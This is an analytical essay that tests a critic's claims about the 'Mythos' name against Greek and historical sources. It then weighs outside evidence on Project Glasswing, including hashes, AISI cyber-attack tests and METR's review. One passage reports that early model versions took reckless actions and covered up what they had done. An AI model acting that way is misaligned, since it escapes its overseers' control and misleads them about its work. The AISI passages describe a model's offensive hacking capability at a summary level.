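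Brisson explains the political reasoning behind such myths. Plato wanted people with knowledge to rule, but they would always be a minority and would need the majority to obey them. Myth could persuade people without violence, because everyone had known the main stories since childhood and enjoyed hearing them. In the *Laws*, Plato recommends that lawmakers put a persuasive preamble before a law, so that citizens obey from conviction before fear of punishment is needed. Brisson says this preamble is usually rhetorical or mythological.

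The philosopher Karl Popper attacked Plato for much the same thing that Malik holds against Anthropic. According to *Are Plato's Myths Philosophical?* (2023), by the political theorist Tae-Yeoun Keum, Popper considered the myth of the metals a betrayal of free criticism and compared it to Nazi racial ideology. Keum defends Plato. She grants that his myths appear to put their claims beyond scrutiny, and that asking for facts or reasons is usually beside the point. But people reason within a picture of the world that argument alone may not be able to change, and she thinks Plato used myths to try to change it. He also acknowledged the limits of his myths. In the *Phaedo*, Socrates ends a long myth about the afterlife by saying that no sensible person would insist that things are exactly as he has described them.

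Malik thinks Plato would see Anthropic's choice of name as sophistry. Plato might well have disapproved of the company, but he himself proposed telling citizens a myth about metals, so his objection could have been that the wrong people were telling the story.

### The sophist

Malik's picture of the sophist, who misleads by selection and arrangement, has some basis in Plato. In the *Sophist*, Plato compares sophists to sculptors who distort the proportions of a huge statue so that it looks right from where the viewers stand. In the *Gorgias*, Socrates gets the orator Gorgias to agree that rhetoric gives a crowd belief without knowledge.

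But Plato's sophists mostly produce belief with arguments. In the *Euthydemus*, two of them refute whatever anyone says, true or false. In a speech defending Helen of Troy, the historical Gorgias called logos a mighty ruler and compared its effect on the soul to that of a drug on the body. Greeks of this period knew that logos, like mythos, could overpower people's judgement, though Malik treats it as the honest alternative. A company could likewise mislead the public with benchmark scores.

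A passage in the *Protagoras* would have suited Malik better. Socrates warns a young man eager to study with Protagoras that a sophist is a kind of merchant who sells food for the soul and praises everything he sells. Someone who buys ordinary food can take it home and ask an expert about it before eating any, but someone who buys teaching has to take it straight into his soul and leaves already better or worse for it. Socrates doesn't mention mythos here, but he is warning about a seller whose goods the buyer can't test first, which is also what worries Malik about Anthropic.

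### Aristotle's plots

Aristotle, who studied under Plato, gave the word a technical meaning. In his *Poetics*, the mythos of a play is its plot, which he defines as the arrangement of the events and calls the soul of tragedy. He says each event should follow from the last by probability or necessity, and he condemns plots whose episodes lack this connection. Playwrights need not use traditional stories, and he mentions a play by Agathon in which both the events and the characters' names were invented. An Aristotelian mythos does not have to be true, but critics can and should ask whether it is coherent.

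### The modern contrast between mythos and logos

"The Greeks set mythos against logos," Malik writes, then adds that the two were more like complements than opposites. Modern authors contributed a good deal to both versions of the contrast.

The German scholar Wilhelm Nestle gave the best-known account of mythos and logos as opposites in *Vom Mythos zum Logos* ("From Mythos to Logos", 1940). The Theopolis Institute's *From Myth to Reason* (2022) quotes its opening page, where Nestle calls them the two poles of human mental life. He held that mythic imagination works in images and arises involuntarily from the unconscious, while logical thought is conceptual and deliberate. He also wrote that the path from one to the other seemed to be reserved for the Aryan peoples, whom he considered the most gifted race. This makes his history of reason a clear example of what Lincoln calls ideology in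 narrative form.

Karen Armstrong, a popular historian of religion, also treats mythos and logos as complements. In *The Battle for God* (2000), she argues that premodern people needed both. Logos was practical and had to correspond to the facts, while mythos gave life meaning and was not open to rational proof. Malik distinguishes them in much the same way, though he doesn't mention her. Armstrong values mythos more than he does, but she warns against basing practical policy on it. That warning would support Malik's argument, since whether to buy, regulate or fear an AI model is a practical decision.

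In "Mythos and Logos" (2011), whose argument he had summarised in his 2009 paper, Fowler examines how much of the contrast between mythos and logos is really Greek. He defends part of it, because Plato clearly distinguished imaginative accounts from reasoned ones, and later Greek writers left hundreds of examples of *mythos* meaning an old and fanciful tale about gods or heroes. But he rejects the step from kinds of tales to kinds of minds, with a mythical age giving way to a rational one. Malik takes a similar step when he writes that the name tells people to operate in "mythos-mode". Protagoras used a mythos as one way of making a point, and he could follow it with a logos for the same audience.

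The Greeks also did not always accept their traditional stories as settled. Fowler counts three accounts of the origin of the Panathenaea, the great festival of Athens, and says such stories were "battling it out in the streets". He also describes the pressures to believe. Parents taught the stories, and people saw gods and heroes on their coins and household furnishings and in their temples. Malik's statement that people inhabit a mythos describes this side of Greek life quite well.

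Fowler also gives an example close to Malik's suspicion of names. A patient tells his doctor that his heart always beats fast. The doctor examines him and solemnly announces that he has tachycardia, which is Greek for a fast heartbeat. The patient may go home relieved, but he has learned nothing. Fowler thinks much mythological reasoning works this way, as when Greeks explained the winds by calling them the children of the monster Typhoeus. Malik similarly says that the great myths of power name things "so the answer is already inside the word". *Tachycardia* can pass for an answer because the patient had asked what was wrong with him, but the name *Mythos* doesn't even appear to answer the questions Malik wanted people to ask, such as how safe the model is or how well it performs.

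## The historical examples: Augustus, divine right and Manifest Destiny

Even if Malik is wrong about the Greek word, he could be right that powerful people use stories to escape questions. He offers Augustus, divine right, Manifest Destiny and Silicon Valley as proof. In all four cases, though, some people disputed the story, often in print and at length. Rulers who wanted to silence them mostly relied on the law or the army.

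### Augustus and the worship of the emperor

Malik is largely right that Augustus accepted worship in the east and made a show of reluctance in Rome. *Augustus and the Cult of the Emperor* (Fishwick, 2014) describes how embassies from Asia and Bithynia, two provinces in what is now Turkey, came to him in the winter of 30–29 BC and asked to pay him honours equal to a god's. Augustus, then still called Octavian, had just won a civil war, and Greeks had been worshipping their rulers for three centuries. He let non-Romans worship him if they also worshipped the goddess Roma. Romans living in the provinces could worship Roma and his dead adoptive father, Julius Caesar.

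In Rome, Augustus had to avoid looking like a king, since Caesar had been killed for looking like one. Fishwick describes a policy that banned direct worship but allowed much that came close to it. From 30 BC Romans made offerings at banquets to his *genius*, or guardian spirit, and in 7 BC he put his own image among the neighbourhood gods at the city's crossroads. He also refused honours conspicuously. Suetonius, in *The Life of Augustus*, says that he melted down silver statues of himself to pay for golden tripods for Apollo. When the people tried to make him dictator, he knelt, bared his chest and begged them not to. Freudenburg, in *Recusatio as Political Theatre*, considers such refusals a device that Augustus perfected over several decades for "performing his hesitancy towards power".

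The western provinces would have given Malik a better example than the eastern ones. Hardly anyone there had worshipped a ruler before, so the Roman authorities introduced the practice. Around 12 BC, when Gauls were unhappy about a census, Augustus's stepson Drusus founded an altar to Roma and Augustus near Lugdunum, now Lyon. This looks very much like a government using a cult to calm its subjects. But Fishwick adds that the council of Gallic delegates who met at the altar could air grievances there and praise or blame the Roman governor.

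It is less clear that the worship exempted Augustus from evidence. The eastern embassies were offering the honours that Greeks customarily gave a victor who had brought peace, and anyone could see that he had won. Augustus also justified himself at length in the *Res Gestae*, an account of his career that he wanted displayed at his tomb. In it he lists the money he gave to citizens and says he restored 82 temples in a single year. The account fits Malik's idea of "controlled revelation" better than it fits exemption from evidence, since Augustus never names Mark Antony, the rival whose defeat left him in sole command.

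Malik also overlooks the name *Augustus* itself. The Senate gave it to Octavian in 27 BC. It means something like "revered", and Romans used the word for sacred places. The historian Cassius Dio, writing more than two centuries later, says that Octavian had wanted to be called Romulus, after the city's founder, but dropped the idea when he saw that people would suspect him of wanting to be king. If Dio is right, Octavian chose his name based on how people would react to it. Nobody has produced comparable evidence about how Anthropic chose *Mythos*.

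### Who wanted the Aeneid

Malik's account of the *Aeneid*, which Augustus supposedly commissioned and then saved from burning, rests on weaker evidence.

The ancient source for the commission is Servius, a commentator who lived about four centuries after Virgil. In his short life of the poet, Living Poets' *Vita Servii*, he writes that Pollio proposed the *Bucolics*, Maecenas the *Georgics* and Augustus the *Aeneid*. An older biography, Living Poets' *Vita Suetonii vulgo Donatiana*, probably by Suetonius, doesn't mention a commission. In that account, Virgil was especially keen to include the origins of Rome and of Augustus. The emperor, away on campaign in Spain, sent pleading letters with joking threats, asking for an outline or any passage. Virgil read him three of the twelve books, but only much later.

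Ancient Roman History 31-14's *Poetry and the Augustan Age* explains that a Roman patron could not order a poem from a poet. The politician Cicero failed to find anyone to celebrate his defeat of a conspiracy, and poets developed a standard form for politely declining such requests. But *Augusteische Kulturpolitik*, a German survey of the debate, cites the classicist Jasper Griffin, who inferred from these refusals that Augustus wanted poems in his praise and expected to get them. "Encouraged" would be a safer word than "commissioned", but the correction does little harm to Malik's argument, since a poem that Augustus only encouraged could serve the emperor just as well.

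The story of the burning is a more serious problem. In the older biography, Virgil planned to spend three years revising the poem, but fell ill in Greece and died at Brundisium in September 19 BC. Before leaving Italy he had asked his friend Varius to burn the *Aeneid* if anything happened to him, and Varius had refused. On his deathbed he kept calling for the manuscript to burn it himself, but nobody brought it. In the end he gave no specific instructions about the poem. He left his writings to Varius and another friend, Tucca, on condition that they publish nothing he would not have published.

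Varius then published the *Aeneid* with light corrections, leaving the unfinished lines as they were. In the Latin, he did this *auctore Augusto*, which Living Poets translates as "on Augustus' authority". An older translation, Suetonius' *The Life of Vergil*, has "at Augustus' request". So Virgil's friends had thwarted him before the emperor did anything. Living Poets' version of Servius is closer to Malik's account, because in it Virgil orders the poem burned and Augustus saves it by having Tucca and Varius edit it.

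The biographers' account suggests Virgil wanted to burn the poem because it was unfinished. Malik gives this reason too, but two sentences later he writes that "the author wanted the mythos destroyed", as though Virgil had turned against its message. The episode may never have happened. Laird (2009), in *Virgil*, calls it "very unlikely to be true", although it was popular enough in antiquity to inspire speeches and short poems, including one in which Augustus pleads for the epic. The guide to sources in Living Poets' *Virgil* calls it a legend. Malik presents it as fact, though his essay warns against stories people receive without verifying them.

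Scholars also disagree about how well the *Aeneid* served Augustus. Jupiter promises the Romans an empire without end, and Aeneas, visiting the underworld, sees a parade of future Romans that includes Augustus, who will bring a golden age. But Aeneas then leaves the underworld by the gate of false dreams, and the poem ends when he kills an enemy, Turnus, who is begging for mercy. Thomas (2001), in *Virgil and the Augustan Reception*, argues that Virgil hid criticism of Augustus in the poem because speaking openly was dangerous. In one of his examples, the Latin for founding a golden age can also mean ending one.

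Thomas's critics reply that readers like him have projected their own distrust of government, and of the Vietnam War in particular, onto Virgil. Thomas bases part of his answer on Servius, who thought that Virgil meant to praise Augustus but repeatedly had to rebut earlier readers who found fault with Aeneas. A reviewer in *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* found Thomas's book persuasive but noted that it ends more cautiously than it begins, allowing that both readings are plausible. Whichever reading is right, people in antiquity could question Rome's founding story. Around the start of the fifth century, the Christian bishop Augustine preached a sermon in which he imagined Virgil admitting that the promise of endless empire was false.

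Malik says Amodei is making the same calculation as Augustus because Anthropic named the model, controls who gets access and decides what story to tell about it. The same is true of most companies with an unreleased product. Augustus, by contrast, commanded the legions and banished the poet Ovid to the Black Sea. He was also chief priest from 12 BC, which weakens Malik's later comparison of Rome's Senate and priests with Amodei's supporters.

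### Divine right as an argument

Malik describes divine right as the "operating system" of medieval monarchy and says the claim lay "outside the evidentiary domain entirely". But the theory that kings answer only to God flourished mainly in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Medieval kings also claimed God's favour, but their subjects sometimes held them to the law. English barons made King John accept Magna Carta in 1215, and Richard II's opponents justified his removal in 1399 with thirty-three written charges.

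James VI of Scotland, the best-known royal defender of divine right, clearly thought the theory needed defending. In 1598, five years before he also became king of England, he published *The Trew Law of Free Monarchies*, a pamphlet on the duties of kings and subjects. In the preface he promises to set out the true grounds "without wasting time vpon refuting the adversaries", but adds that readers will find most of their "great gunnes" answered. He argues from the Bible, from Scottish history and by comparing a king to a father. He also addresses objections, such as the claim that a king makes a contract with his people at his coronation. In *True Law of Free Monarchies*, a modern-spelling excerpt, he says he has "at length proved" that the king is above the law, though a good king will choose to follow it.

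A speech that James I made to the English Parliament in the Banqueting Chamber on 21 March 1610 is much better evidence for Malik. James told the members that it is blasphemy to dispute what God may do, and likewise sedition for subjects to dispute what a king may do "in the height of his power". Just kings, he said, would always be willing to declare what they *will* do. He was prepared to explain his decisions as long as nobody questioned his right to make them. In the same speech, he recalled his wish that the king's heart were "a Crystal glass" so that his listeners could see into it. This combination resembles Malik's complaint that Project Glasswing had a transparent name and a closed door.

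Yet James was speaking during a dispute about that right. John Cowell, a lawyer, had published a legal dictionary that placed the king above the law. The journal of the House of Commons for 3 March 1610 records a complaint about the book's "Presumptuous Novelty" and its dangerous consequences. James responded by suppressing the dictionary, even though it favored the king.

The argument continued for most of the century. In 1644, during the civil wars, the Scottish minister Samuel Rutherford attacked royal claims one question at a time in *Lex Rex*, which gives eight arguments against the idea that royal birth is as good as anointing by God. After the monarchy returned in 1660, the authorities had the book burned. The landowner Robert Filmer defended royal power by tracing it to the authority that God gave Adam over his children. His *Patriarcha* was published in 1680, long after his death,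 and the philosopher John Locke devoted the first of his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) to refuting it. Locke argued that Genesis gives Adam dominion over animals, not over other people, and that even if Adam had been king of the whole world, nobody could say who his heir was.

Locke asked for evidence, since a king who inherited from Adam should be able to show a line of descent. Filmer had tried to supply the kind of evidence his age respected, mostly biblical texts. So people did question divine right, but they risked a charge of sedition if they did it at the wrong time. This danger came from the king's courts and would have existed whatever story the king told about his title.

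### The trial of Charles I

Malik sees the execution of James's son, Charles I, as the moment when people claimed that law and evidence had authority over a king's story. But both sides at the trial appealed to law, and it was the court that refused to let anyone question its authority.

After Charles lost the civil wars, most members of the House of Commons wanted to keep negotiating with him. On 6 December 1648, Colonel Thomas Pride and his soldiers stopped many of them from entering the House. The remaining members voted to put the king on trial, but the House of Lords refused to agree. On 4 January 1649, the Commons declared that the people were the source of all just power under God and that the Commons, as their representatives, could make law without the king or the Lords. Two days later they created a High Court of Justice with 135 commissioners, many of whom never attended.

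The trial opened in Westminster Hall on 20 January. John Cook, the prosecutor, accused Charles of making war on Parliament and the people. Charles asked by what lawful authority the court had brought him there and refused to plead until he got an answer. His claim that God had entrusted the kingdom to him fits Malik's account, but he also objected on legal grounds that the Commons had never been a court of law, that the Lords had no part in the proceedings, and that there was no precedent for trying a king. He argued that if a power without law could do this to him, none of his subjects could be sure of their lives or property.

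John Bradshaw, the lawyer who presided, answered that the court sat by the authority of the Commons of England, was satisfied with that authority and would not let a prisoner dispute it. After Charles had refused to plead on three days, the court treated his silence as a confession. It did hear thirty-three witnesses, many of whom had seen Charles with his army, but in another room and without him present. Before the sentence on 27 January, Bradshaw finally gave a long defence of the proceedings, citing precedents that included the fall of Richard II. Fifty-nine commissioners signed the death warrant, and Charles was executed on 30 January.

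The claim that a king must answer to the law was as radical as Malik says. But Bradshaw refused to discuss jurisdiction, much as James refused to have his power disputed, and Bradshaw could refuse because the army was behind him. A better example of a story proving more persuasive than an argument is *Eikon Basilike*, a book of reflections and prayers published under Charles's name just after his execution. It presented him as a martyr and went through dozens of editions within a year, even though his side had just lost power. The poet John Milton wrote a chapter-by-chapter reply for the new government, which reached far fewer readers.

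### Manifest Destiny

Malik's third example, the phrase "manifest destiny", appeared in the summer of 1845 in "Annexation", an essay in the *United States Magazine and Democratic Review*, which John O'Sullivan edited. The essay told Americans to stop opposing the annexation of Texas and accused foreign powers of trying to obstruct "our manifest destiny to overspread the continent". So Malik is right that the phrase began as an attempt to end an argument. The Senate had narrowly approved annexation that February, by 27 votes to 25.

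The second article, in the *New York Morning News* on 27 December 1845, supports Malik even more strongly. It concerned Oregon, claimed by both Britain and the United States. The writer thought the American legal title was sound but dismissed claims based on discovery, exploration and settlement as "cobweb tissues". He wrote that even if Britain had all the legal arguments and America had none, the American claim would still be better, by right of manifest destiny. Malik doesn't quote this passage, but it is the clearest case in any of his examples of someone declaring that evidence could make no difference.

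Neither article was signed. The historian Julius Pratt credited O'Sullivan with the phrase in 1927, and most later writers followed him. In 2001 the historian Linda Hudson compared writing styles and argued that Jane McManus Storm Cazneau, a journalist who worked for O'Sullivan, had written "Annexation". O'Sullivan's biographer Robert Sampson rejected her argument. Malik states as fact that O'Sullivan coined the phrase. That is still the usual view, but it is open to doubt.

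Malik's boldest claim is that within a decade Manifest Destiny was "operating as received truth". On 3 January 1846, within a week of the Oregon article, an opponent mocked the idea in the House of Representatives. Robert Winthrop, a congressman from Massachusetts, said the right of Manifest Destiny would be a new chapter in the law of nations, and supposed that only "the universal Yankee nation" would enjoy it. That June the United States accepted a treaty that split Oregon with Britain and gave it far less than the keenest expansionists had demanded.

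The war with Mexico is harder to interpret. The House seems to have accepted a story under pressure in May 1846, when only fourteen members voted against the war after President James Polk announced that Mexicans had shed American blood on American soil. But in December 1847 Abraham Lincoln, then a new congressman, introduced resolutions asking Polk to identify the exact spot, and less than two weeks later the House voted 85 to 81 that the president had begun the war "unnecessarily and unconstitutionally". The historian Frederick Merk concluded in 1963 that Manifest Destiny had never had support to match its ambitions. By the mid-1850s, when Malik says it was accepted as plain fact, Americans were fighting bitterly over whether new territory would have slavery, and public anger helped stop a scheme to take Cuba from Spain.

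These votes show what politicians would say in public. They show much less about the settlers who moved west, many of whom may well have experienced the phrase as reality, as Malik says. The Native Americans and Mexicans whose land the settlers took had no vote in the matter.

"Annexation" closed by predicting that 250 or 300 million Americans would live under the flag by 1945. The actual number was about 140 million.

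### Silicon Valley and Peter Thiel

Malik knows Silicon Valley better than Rome, and he is right that its founding stories flatter it. Steve Wozniak, who started Apple with Steve Jobs, said in 2014 that the garage where the company supposedly began was "a bit of a myth", since they designed and manufactured nothing there. Theranos would have been a much better example for Malik. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, dropped out of Stanford and raised more than $700 million for a blood-testing device that outsiders could not examine. The journalist John Carreyrou began to expose its failures in 2015, and a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in 2022.

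Malik gives no source for the view he attributes to Peter Thiel, that early belief makes a start-up's claims come true. Thiel's book *Zero to One* (2014), written with Blake Masters, comes close to this in places. It describes a start-up as the largest group of people one can convince of a plan to build a different future, and it compares the best start-ups to mild cults. But Thiel also expects these start-ups to be right. He advises founders to look for a truth that few others have noticed, and he partly blames the failure of many clean-energy companies on products that were barely better than existing ones. He defends myth, warning businesses not to "mistake disenchantment for wisdom", but he also thinks the greatest danger for a founder is to become "so certain of his own myth that he loses his mind". Malik quotes neither remark, though the second is close to his own view.

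### Malik's list of shared features

Malik ends with three features that he finds in "every significant deployment of mythos". His own examples fit them unevenly:

| Example | Evidence missing or unwelcome | Answer inside the name | Insiders and outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augustus | Partly: he advertised his deeds but left out awkward facts | Yes, "revered" | Weakly: most of his subjects could join the worship |
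| Divine right | Partly: kings argued their case but called some questions sedition | Yes | Weakly: the claim covered every subject |
| Manifest Destiny | Yes, in the Oregon article | Yes | Yes: Americans and the people they displaced |
| Silicon Valley | Sometimes, as at Theranos | No single name | Yes: those who know the secret and those who don't |
| Mythos Preview | Partly: most outsiders could not use the model | Only on Malik's definition of the word | Yes: chosen partners and everyone else |

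Malik illustrates the second feature with four words, "Manifest. Divine. Destiny. Mythos." People use *manifest* to say that a claim is obvious, *divine* to say that God supports it, and *destiny* to say that it will come true anyway. *Mythos* implies no such assurance, so it belongs on the list only if the reader accepts Malik's account of the Greek.

The third feature combines two divisions that needn't match. Malik pairs "the trusted and the untrusted" with "the believers and the skeptics", but a security engineer at one of Anthropic's partners could use the model and be unimpressed, while an enthusiast with no access could believe everything in the announcement. Priesthoods usually expect faith from the people they admit, whereas a software company testing Mythos Preview on its own code would have good reason to look for the model's mistakes.

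The list also fits many ordinary names. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 gave American investigators wider powers of surveillance. Its title implied that anyone who opposed it was unpatriotic, and much of the evidence about how the government used it was available only to people with clearance. Critics still attacked it for years. Coca-Cola fits the list almost as well. It has a secret recipe that very few employees know, and for years it sold the drink as "the Real Thing". Nobody calls those employees a priesthood, because customers can taste the drink and regulators can test it.

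Malik's list leaves out a way to stop people from checking the claims. James had the law of sedition, and Theranos had lawyers who threatened former employees for talking. If Anthropic had something comparable, it was control over who could use the model and publish what they found.

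## Project Glasswing and what outsiders could check

Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview, which also determined much of what the public could learn about it. Malik complained about this and predicted that the company's proof would not "survive scrutiny". He didn't specify what the proof would have to establish, and Anthropic had made several claims that need different kinds of evidence. By 7 June, when he posted the essay, outsiders had good evidence that the model was unusually skilled at finding flaws in software. They had weaker evidence about how dangerous this made it, and very little about how Anthropic had achieved it.

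### The programme as announced

Project Glasswing started on 7 April with eleven outside partners: Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software before attackers could exploit them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source organisations. It also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

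Anthropic did not plan to release the model to everyone, because the skills that help defenders find flaws would also help attackers. Anthropic says in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, did not require this decision. So the company's leaders used their own judgement, and outsiders had no published threshold to compare the test results with. This fits Malik's portrayal of Anthropic as answering to nobody.

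Some of the secrecy would have existed whatever the model was called. Security researchers normally keep a flaw secret until the people responsible for the software have fixed it, since publishing it earlier would help attackers. Withholding the details of unfixed flaws was therefore a security policy, although Malik writes of the division between insiders and outsiders, "That is not a security policy." His objection is stronger against the restriction on the model itself, which also stopped outsiders from testing claims that had nothing to do with security.

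### The butterfly

Anthropic named the project after the glasswing butterfly, *Greta oto*, and gave two explanations in a footnote. The butterfly's transparent wings let it hide in plain sight, as flaws in software do. They also help it escape harm, which Anthropic compares to "the transparency we're advocating for in our approach".

Malik saw a contradiction between the see-through wings and a project that only trusted organisations could see into. "The name performs openness so the structure does not have to," he wrote. If the wings stand for hidden flaws, there is no contradiction, because the name describes the problem the partners were trying to solve. But Anthropic also used the wings to claim transparency for itself, so Malik was entitled to hold it to that. The company had promised to share what it learned, but this transparency was limited because the public would hear about the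 work from the company that ran it.

Malik could have said more about the biology. The glasswing butterfly's transparent wings make it hard for predators to see, so they are an odd symbol for a company that wants people to look closely.

### Flaws that anyone could inspect

The easiest claims to check concerned flaws that programmers had already fixed. Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem. The model had also found several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers.

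All three projects publish their source code, so a programmer who doubted Anthropic could compare the code before and after each repair and judge whether the flaw was real. The people who maintain the software do not work for Anthropic, and they took the reports seriously enough to change their code.

However, a repair doesn't show how someone found the flaw. Anthropic wrote that the model found nearly all the flaws described in its technical post without human guidance, but nobody can confirm that by reading the code. The code also doesn't show how many false alarms the model raised. Anthropic also chose the examples, presumably impressive ones.

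They were also a tiny sample of the thousands of serious flaws that Anthropic claimed to have found, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In its summary of the technical post, daily.dev, a news site for programmers, reports that over 99% of the flaws remained unpatched, so outsiders could inspect fewer than ten of every thousand that Anthropic claimed in April.

### Hashes for the flaws still secret

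Anthropic published cryptographic hashes for many of the unpatched flaws, which let people check a claim later without reading it now. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The widely used SHA-256 always produces 64. The same document always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the string.

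Suppose Anthropic writes a report about a flaw and publishes only its hash in April. Attackers learn nothing useful from the hash. Once the maintainers have fixed the flaw, Anthropic releases the report, and anyone can hash it. If the result matches the hash from April, Anthropic must have had that exact report in April. To cheat, the company would have needed to prepare two different reports with the same hash. With SHA-256, finding such a pair by brute force takes around 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is far beyond any computer.

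A matching hash shows that a report existed, word for word, by the date the hash was published. It doesn't show whether the flaw is real, which programmers still have to judge from the code, or whether a model or a person found it. A dishonest company could also publish hashes for hundreds of mostly worthless reports and later release only the good ones, so outsiders should count the hashes whose reports never appear.

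On 7 June, outsiders still could not check a claim if Anthropic had published only the hash of the report behind it. But Anthropic could not change the report unnoticed, because the new version would not match the hash, and a company that expected its claims to fail would have been foolish to publish one. Malik doesn't mention the hashes.

### The British government's tests

Outsiders got more direct evidence from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. AISI got access to Mythos Preview, ran its own tests and, weeks before Malik's essay, published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

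Some of the tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must find a weakness in a specially prepared system and retrieve hidden text. On the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

AISI also built simulated computer networks, because a real attack requires many steps in the right order. One of these, called "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16. Ten attempts is a small sample, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps is better evidence of an improvement, because it also includes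 progress made in the failed attempts.

The model failed to complete another simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so AISI could not conclude much about the model's ability to attack the equipment.

AISI's simulations had no human defenders, lacked common defensive tools and did not penalise the model for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

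In May, AISI tested a newer version, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The rise from three successes to six on "The Last Ones" could easily be luck, but no model had completed "Cooling Tower" before. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber abilities of AI models were doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both beat the faster estimate by a wide margin, though AISI could not yet tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

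These tests are strong evidence against the idea that no proof would survive scrutiny, because AISI designed them, ran them and published their weaknesses. They also make Mythos Preview look less exceptional than its name suggests, since a competitor had a model in the same range within weeks. Malik could fairly have replied that AISI needed Anthropic's permission to use the model and that most readers still had to trust results they couldn't check themselves, but AISI doesn't earn money from Anthropic's subscriptions.

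### Doubts among security writers

Several security writers were unconvinced that the model was as dangerous as Anthropic suggested. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, correctly wrote that the question was still open because AISI had not been able to establish whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. The article also said the model struggled with complex, realistic chains of attack, but this criticism looked weaker after the newer version completed both simulations.

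In *Mythos or mirage*, a post for the security firm Airbus Protect, Jowers (2026) compared the excitement to earlier waves of enthusiasm for machine learning in security, which usually ended in disappointment. He advised the people who design companies' defences to look past the marketing to the extra work and risk that the model would bring. Anthropic made a related point in June, writing that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and fixing the flaws that such models find. More reports may not make a company safer if its security team has no time to read them.

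Mike Masnick, who founded the technology blog Techdirt, had heard from people in the industry that the tool was good and useful but "not magical". He thought the truth lay somewhere between brilliant marketing and proper caution.

These doubts are narrower than Malik's. They concern how much difference the model would make to an organisation that already defends itself well. Nobody outside Anthropic and its partners had strong evidence on that question in June.

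### What the partners could see

On 2 June, five days before Malik's essay, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the project's roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, or about 200 each on average. Anthropic was also adding around 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most partners' software could affect more than 100 million people.

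Each partner could examine the flaws in its own software, but only Anthropic could add them all up. Outsiders couldn't recount the total while so many of the flaws remained secret, and they couldn't tell how consistently the partners had judged which flaws were serious. The figure of 10,000 was therefore Anthropic's statement about its own product, and Malik's complaint fully applies to it.

Some partners also had an interest in the model's success. Amazon and Google had invested billions in Anthropic, and both sold access to Mythos Preview through their cloud services, as did Microsoft. But Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic, and either would have gained if the model had disappointed. If the claim had been empty, security teams at about fifty organisations, some of them rivals, would have had to stay silent for two months. The terms of access may have limited what partners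 could say in public, but silence on that scale would be hard to maintain. So it's reasonable to believe that the partners found a great many real flaws, even though nobody outside could confirm the number.

### What only Anthropic could see

Anthropic published the model's safety evaluations and benchmark scores on the day it announced the name Mythos, in a system card of more than 240 pages. It was the company's first system card for a model it was not putting on general sale. Malik thinks the name discourages people from asking for these evaluations and scores.

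The card includes much that an advertiser would have left out. Anthropic considers Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but rates the overall risk from misaligned behaviour as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The card describes reckless actions by early versions and cases where the model covered up what it had done. It also reports tests by outside groups, including government organisations.

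Most readers still couldn't repeat Anthropic's own tests because they didn't have the model. This matters because Anthropic's account needed correcting. On 8 April, the company removed a quotation that it had attributed to Mythos Preview but that came from Opus 4.6. It also revised its summary of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group that had assessed the model's welfare, to match the latest version of the group's report. Eleos could compare that summary with its own report, but outsiders had only Anthropic's summary of the internal tests.

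The evidence was weakest on how Anthropic had made the model so capable. This matters because if AI models are speeding up the research that produces better models, progress could become too fast for anyone to supervise. Anthropic's safety rules set the threshold for this at AI compressing two years of progress into one. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that the gains in Mythos Preview exceeded the earlier trend but came from causes other than AI assistance, so the model did not cross the threshold. Anthropic held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

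*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in capability, quotes Anthropic's reasons for believing that AI had not contributed much to it. The company had interviewed the people responsible for the advances, and they confirmed this. It called the interviews its most direct evidence but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive. This clear concession to Malik's argument was in print two months before he wrote his essay.

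He also missed an outside review that had already found similar evidence inadequate. On 8 May, METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published its assessment of the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were being used, which METR thought provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the important possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it was able to take it over.

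This is the best support Malik could have found at the time for his sentence about scrutiny, because METR had scrutinised the evidence and found it inadequate. But METR did not find that the conclusion was false, and it was reviewing an argument about the pace of research, not about whether Mythos Preview could find flaws in software.

### Release, withdrawal and return

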